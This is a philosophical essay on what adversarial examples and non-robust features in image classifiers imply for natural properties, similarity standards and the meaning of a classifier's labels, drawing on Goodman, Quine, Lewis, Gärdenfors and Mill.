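### Signal, noise and artefacts

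Buckner thinks adversarial examples reopen Goodman's riddle in a way that Quine could not have anticipated. Non-robust features are not natural in Quine's sense, because people's innate standard of similarity does not pick them out. But Quine never showed that such features are unfit for prediction, and he expected science to move beyond the innate standard. Buckner argues that Quine would probably have accepted features that only networks detect if scientists could use them to predict and control more.

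Protein folding is one speculative example. On its first entry in a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, the network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may predict these shapes by detecting complicated patterns spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner compares these patterns to non-robust features. Scientists who relied on them might predict well without gaining any sense of understanding, which many philosophers regard as the aim of explanation.

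But scientists need to know where a pattern comes from before they rely on it. Much of the debate was based on the assumption that a non-robust feature must be either signal, meaning a real pattern in the data, or random noise. Buckner adds a third possibility, artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact can be highly predictive, so it is easy to mistake for a property of the thing under study.

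One of his examples is the Doppler effect. If a train moves at a tenth of the speed of sound and its horn vibrates 400 times a second, someone beside the track hears about 444 vibrations a second as the train approaches and 364 after it has passed. A listener who doesn't know about the effect may conclude that the horn has changed its note, but forecasters can use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

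The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the approximation is poor near jumps in the signal. For a signal that alternates between −1 and 1, the sum of the first five waves peaks at 1.18, a twentieth of a cycle from each jump. The sum of the first 125 waves still peaks at 1.18, but only one five-hundredth of a cycle from the jump. The overshoot therefore shows accurately where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests that a doctor could use the overshoot to find the phases of a heartbeat, but that using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes.

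The experiments include examples of all three of Buckner's categories. The fine detail that lets networks recognise ImageNet photographs is signal, at least relative to the photographs, because it is in them before any network processes them. The network that became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels was fitting noise. Interference between overlapping features is the best candidate for an artefact, because it depends on both how the network stores its features and which features occur together in the data.

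But a camera is also an instrument, and it can leave traces in the photographs it takes. In Golan and colleagues' imaginary example, a network separates pets from wild animals by traces of the photographer's equipment. Whether these traces count as signal or artefact depends on whether one is studying photographs or animals. Ilyas and colleagues' results establish that many non-robust features are properties of the photographs, but not how many are properties of the animals photographed, such as frogs.

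Buckner proposes to detect artefacts by triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several different ways and trust answers that keep recurring. Non-robust features often recur across architectures but seldom across training objectives. However, an artefact can recur as reliably as a signal. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, strong correlations in the data led to almost the same interference in every network. To rule out artefacts of photography, researchers would also have to vary the cameras.

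The longer paper also proposes a causal test. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged pattern across the visual field, when cycling through one particular forest on sunny days. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but removing it with medication would not have changed the forest. Editing a photograph can't show that a cat's ears are real and pixel patterns are not, because painting over the ears also leaves the cat unchanged. An experimenter would have to change the animal, for example by trimming its fur, and see which features change in new photographs.

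### Naturalness as a fact about the world

Lewis wrote that "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", and that almost all of them are causally irrelevant (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). For him, the natural properties are the few exceptions, and a property does not become natural by being useful for prediction.

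The relabelling experiment gives Lewis's followers a useful argument that predictive success is not enough to make a property natural. If it were, a faint pattern that identifies frogs in CIFAR-10 would be as natural as having webbed feet. Hardly anyone believes that, and Lewis's followers can explain why. Webbed feet help a frog swim, while the pattern may do nothing outside the photographs.

This view also allows perceivers to detect different properties. Many animals have four types of colour sensor, and Buckner describes plumage that looks bland to most people but conspicuous to birds with these sensors. The birds detect a real difference that people miss, so their disagreement with people is no reason to think that resemblance depends on who is looking. A network and a person could likewise each detect some real properties and miss others.

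It is hard to say which of two properties is more natural. Lewis held that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, such as electric charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Theodore Sider's worry that green and grue may both have only infinite definitions in those terms, which would make them equally natural.

Measuring naturalness by length of definition may even favour the wrong feature in photographs. A linear pattern in a CIFAR-10 image can be defined by 3,072 weights and an instruction to add up the weighted pixel values. Nobody can write a comparable definition of "shows a cat", but it would surely be much longer, because it would have to cover cats in every pose and light. By that measure, the pattern is more natural than the property people care about.

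A better measure for this purpose may come from John Stuart Mill, whose account of kinds Khalidi starts from. Mill thought that the members of a good category share many properties besides the ones used to sort them. The botanist Carl Linnaeus had classified plants by counting the parts of their flowers, and Mill objected that plants with the same count have little else in common. The category "cat" does well by this test, since animals that look like cats also share a diet, an anatomy and an ancestry. A pixel pattern that predicts the label "cat" and little else is more like Linnaeus's count. Li and colleagues found that such features were of little use for other training tasks, which supports the comparison, though only for the tasks they tried.

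But a property can fail Mill's test and still be natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many philosophers following Mill deny that white things form a natural kind, because they have nothing else important in common, even if being white is a fairly natural property. A faint texture could likewise be a fairly natural property even if the things that have it don't form a natural kind.

The experiments can't refute Lewis's view, because it makes no prediction about which properties a network will learn. But they weaken one argument for it. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, argues that science would not work so well if its concepts did not capture the structure of the world. Networks that succeed by using non-robust features show that success on one source of data is easy to achieve, so the argument has to rest on success across very different circumstances. Scientific concepts often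 have that wider success, but nobody has shown it for most non-robust features.

### Naturalness relative to a perceiver or theory

The opposing view is that a property is natural only relative to a kind of perceiver, or to a theory, as the philosopher Barry Taylor proposed in 1993.

The standard example of a natural predicate, "green", is also the best evidence that naturalness depends partly on the perceiver. Green seems natural compared with grue, but much of what unites green things comes from the human eye. Some lights that look equally green to people are metamers, which have different spectra, and an animal with other colour sensors would not group them together. People also chose the perturbation budget to suit human vision, and that budget determines which features count as robust. If even green is partly a fact about people, a network's preferred features may differ from ours only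 in suiting a different perceiver.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gives a precise account of when a property is natural for a perceiver. He represents objects as points in a conceptual space, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness, and distance stands for dissimilarity. A natural property is a convex region of this space, which means that anything between two points in the region is also in it. Green meets this condition because everything between two shades of green is green. If time is added as a dimension, grue doesn't meet it. The point halfway between a green emerald a year before t and a blue one a year after t is a blue-green stone at t, which isn't grue.

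Scholz explains that Gärdenfors intends convexity as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a property to be natural. For example, being anything other than black is convex, but few people would call that a natural property.

A classifier shows how much depends on the choice of space. In its last step, a typical network computes a score for each category c from a list of activations a, using weights w and a constant b, and gives the label with the highest score. It therefore assigns a to category c when, for every other category j,

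w_c·a + b_c > w_j·a + b_j

If two lists of activations satisfy this condition, so does any mixture of them, because mixing them mixes both sides of the inequality in the same proportions. Every category of every such network is therefore convex in the space of its last activations, and so meets the convexity criterion there. This is true of standard networks, robust networks and even networks that have memorised shuffled labels, and it is true of a "gibbon" category that includes the altered panda. It doesn't show whether these categories would meet the criterion in a human space.

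Goodman's symmetry between "green" and "grue" also applies to conceptual spaces. In a space whose basic dimension runs from grue to bleen, green, rather than grue, splits into two pieces. Gärdenfors recognised the problem of choosing between conceptual spaces and answered, like Quine, that evolution adapts the human one to the world.

Scholz finds this answer insufficient. Evolution favours whatever helps survival, which sometimes includes false beliefs. Mistaking a bear for a boulder is more dangerous than mistaking a boulder for a bear, so people may have evolved to see living things where there are none. Concepts of ghosts could well be convex too. Scholz concludes that Gärdenfors can justify predictions only by pointing out that they have worked so far, and that a full account of naturalness needs a component that doesn't depend on the mind.

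There is a fair objection to the view that naturalness is only a perceiver's own standard. Perceivers can choose their goals, but which methods achieve those goals depends on the world. If a network learned to recognise frogs by the traces of one camera, it would fail on photographs from another, and calling those traces natural would not prevent the failure.

A more moderate relative view avoids the problem. Khalidi credits Mill with observing that geologists sort fossils by period, while zoologists sort the same fossils by family. Both classifications capture real differences, and which one matters depends on the question. Human and network similarity could be related in this way. But each classification must still fit facts that don't depend on the classifier, so this view is much closer to Lewis's than it first appears. The two views still differ on whether some classifications are better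 than others apart from any purpose, and no experiment on networks provides evidence about that.

### Acuity and training objectives

A third response is that the experiments have little to do with similarity. On this view, people ignore non-robust features because they can't see them, and networks use them because any feature that predicts the label helps reduce the training loss. We can't infer from either fact which things really resemble each other. Similarly, someone with poor eyesight may miss a cat's whiskers in a photograph and call the cat a fox, but glasses would correct the mistake without changing that person's idea of what cats are like.

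People and networks do differ in acuity. ImageNet photographs that contain only the finest detail look plain grey to people, so people can't use that detail. But acuity can't fully explain the difference in judgment, because people often ignore the patterns even when they can see them. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on people's answers, even when they were large enough to see. If people lacked only acuity, making the patterns larger should have brought their answers closer to the network's.

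Acuity also can't explain mismatches in the other direction. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, so its input contains the difference between a photograph of a dog and a patch of static that produces the same late activations. The network's later layers discard that difference. When Reznik and colleagues' robust networks classified a picture differently from people, with one answer being a lion and the other a garbage truck, the people could see the picture clearly.

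Training objectives help explain why networks and people judge similarity differently. A classifier is trained only to predict labels, while people also use their eyes to find food, avoid obstacles and handle objects. This would account for features that help to predict labels but have little other use. The two standards still differ, even if training objectives explain why. Quine likewise explained the human standard by its usefulness to people's ancestors. Other factors must also contribute, because networks with the same objective can still classify many images differently.

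The third response is right that none of this affects naturalness in Lewis's sense. But its conclusion that the experiments have no bearing on similarity is wrong, because the experiments measure how perceivers treat images, and networks and people treat many images differently even when both have access to the same information.

### One standard, many standards or none

Networks must have some standard of similarity beyond prediction, although Ilyas and colleagues' remark that ears are no more natural to a classifier than any equally predictive feature suggests that they have none.

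Suppose images have only three pixels, each black or white, so there are eight possible images. A learner has labels, either "cat" or "dog", for five of them. Eight rules fit those five labels, one for each way of labelling the other three images. For any of these three, four rules give "cat" and four give "dog", so a learner that chose rules only by whether they fit the known labels would have to guess. Real networks classify new photographs far better than chance, so they must favour some rules over others. Quine made the same point about animals and the red circle.

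It is less clear whether these preferences amount to a single standard. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others, and robust networks agree closely about how photographs vary within a category. But most networks' late-stage metamers are hardly recognisable to people or to other standard networks. On images designed to make robust networks disagree, other robust networks agreed with one another no more than they did with people. The evidence fits several overlapping standards better than a single machine standard. People may not have a single standard either, since their judgements change with context.

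Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use the shape that defines a sweater, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might also use cues that people don't use, such as a texture typical of sweaters, or accidents of the dataset, such as the background.

He argues that networks learn more than accidental patterns, because engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with little extra data. There is also evidence that networks learn human concepts. In one method, researchers collect pictures that do and don't show a concept, find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups, and test whether moving along it changes the network's answer. They found that a network used colours such as red and yellow to recognise fire engines.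 But the method requires examples of the concept, so researchers can't use it to discover a concept that no person has, and they are more likely to find a network's human concepts than its non-human ones.

Freiesleben also concludes that even if the panda's texture looks like a gibbon's to the network, the animal's shape should outweigh it. On this view, the network may have some of the right concepts but weigh them wrongly. This agrees with the evidence that people detect some of what perturbations add but give it little weight.

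He also speculates that there are many more useful non-human concepts than human ones. This is easy to believe but hard to state precisely. If every function that predicts a label counts as a concept, the claim is true but trivial, because there are infinitely many such functions and most are tiny variations on one another. A more interesting claim would need a rule for when two functions count as the same concept. That rule requires a standard of similarity for concepts, which natural properties were supposed to provide.

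Freiesleben suggests that if networks did converge on human concepts, this would indicate that people developed those concepts to solve prediction tasks and have no special talent for finding natural kinds. So far they have converged only partly. He thinks networks may need other tasks, such as generating data or acting in the world, before they develop concepts that match human ones or natural kinds. He also allows that human concepts may be only social conventions.

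### What "cat" means when a classifier uses it

On the standard interpretation of Lewis, which Drobňák (2017) describes, a word's meaning depends on how well each candidate fits the word's use and how natural the candidate is. This view, reference magnetism, makes a prediction about a network trained on pictures labeled "cat". The label has at least three candidate meanings: pictures of cats, pictures with the faint cat pattern, and whatever pictures this network labels "cat".

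The third candidate fits the network's use perfectly, but it is extremely gerrymandered and makes error impossible. Suppose the first candidate, cat, fits 95% of the network's answers on ordinary photographs. If its greater naturalness outweighs the five-point loss of fit, reference magnetism favours it, so the label means cat and the network's answers on adversarial examples are mistakes.

The result depends on which uses count. If half of them are attacked pictures on which the network is always wrong, the fit of "cat" falls to 47.5%, and naturalness has to make up more than half of the total. Counting the attacked pictures also helps the second candidate, which fits many of them and is less gerrymandered than the third. If a shorter definition makes a property more natural, the pattern may beat "cat" on both fit and naturalness. Someone who expects reference magnetism to select the familiar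 meaning therefore needs a different measure of naturalness, such as Mill's.

Lewis may not have held this theory. Brian Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, gives four arguments against the orthodox interpretation of Lewis. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* also considers "parochial eligibility". If eligibility depends on the interpreter's own concepts, people will interpret the label as "cat", but an interpreter with the network's preferences might not.

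A more basic doubt is whether a classifier's behaviour determines any meaning. Lewis's theory is about thinkers with beliefs and desires, and a classifier has neither in any obvious way. A CIFAR-10 network has ten numbered outputs rather than words, and people keep a separate list matching each number to a kind of animal or vehicle. If someone swapped "cat" and "truck" on the list, nothing in the network would change, but its correct answers for cats and trucks would become wrong.

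The word's meaning therefore comes from the people who wrote the list and labelled the photographs. That makes the gibbon label a mistake, since those people meant gibbons. It doesn't settle whether the numbered output means anything apart from the name people give it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers can extend to AI systems the theories on which facts outside a speaker's head help determine what words mean. On such a theory, the network's training history could count as well as its present behaviour. But a standard classifier's training history includes both cats and the faint patterns that came with them in the photographs, so it doesn't obviously settle which of the two the output means.
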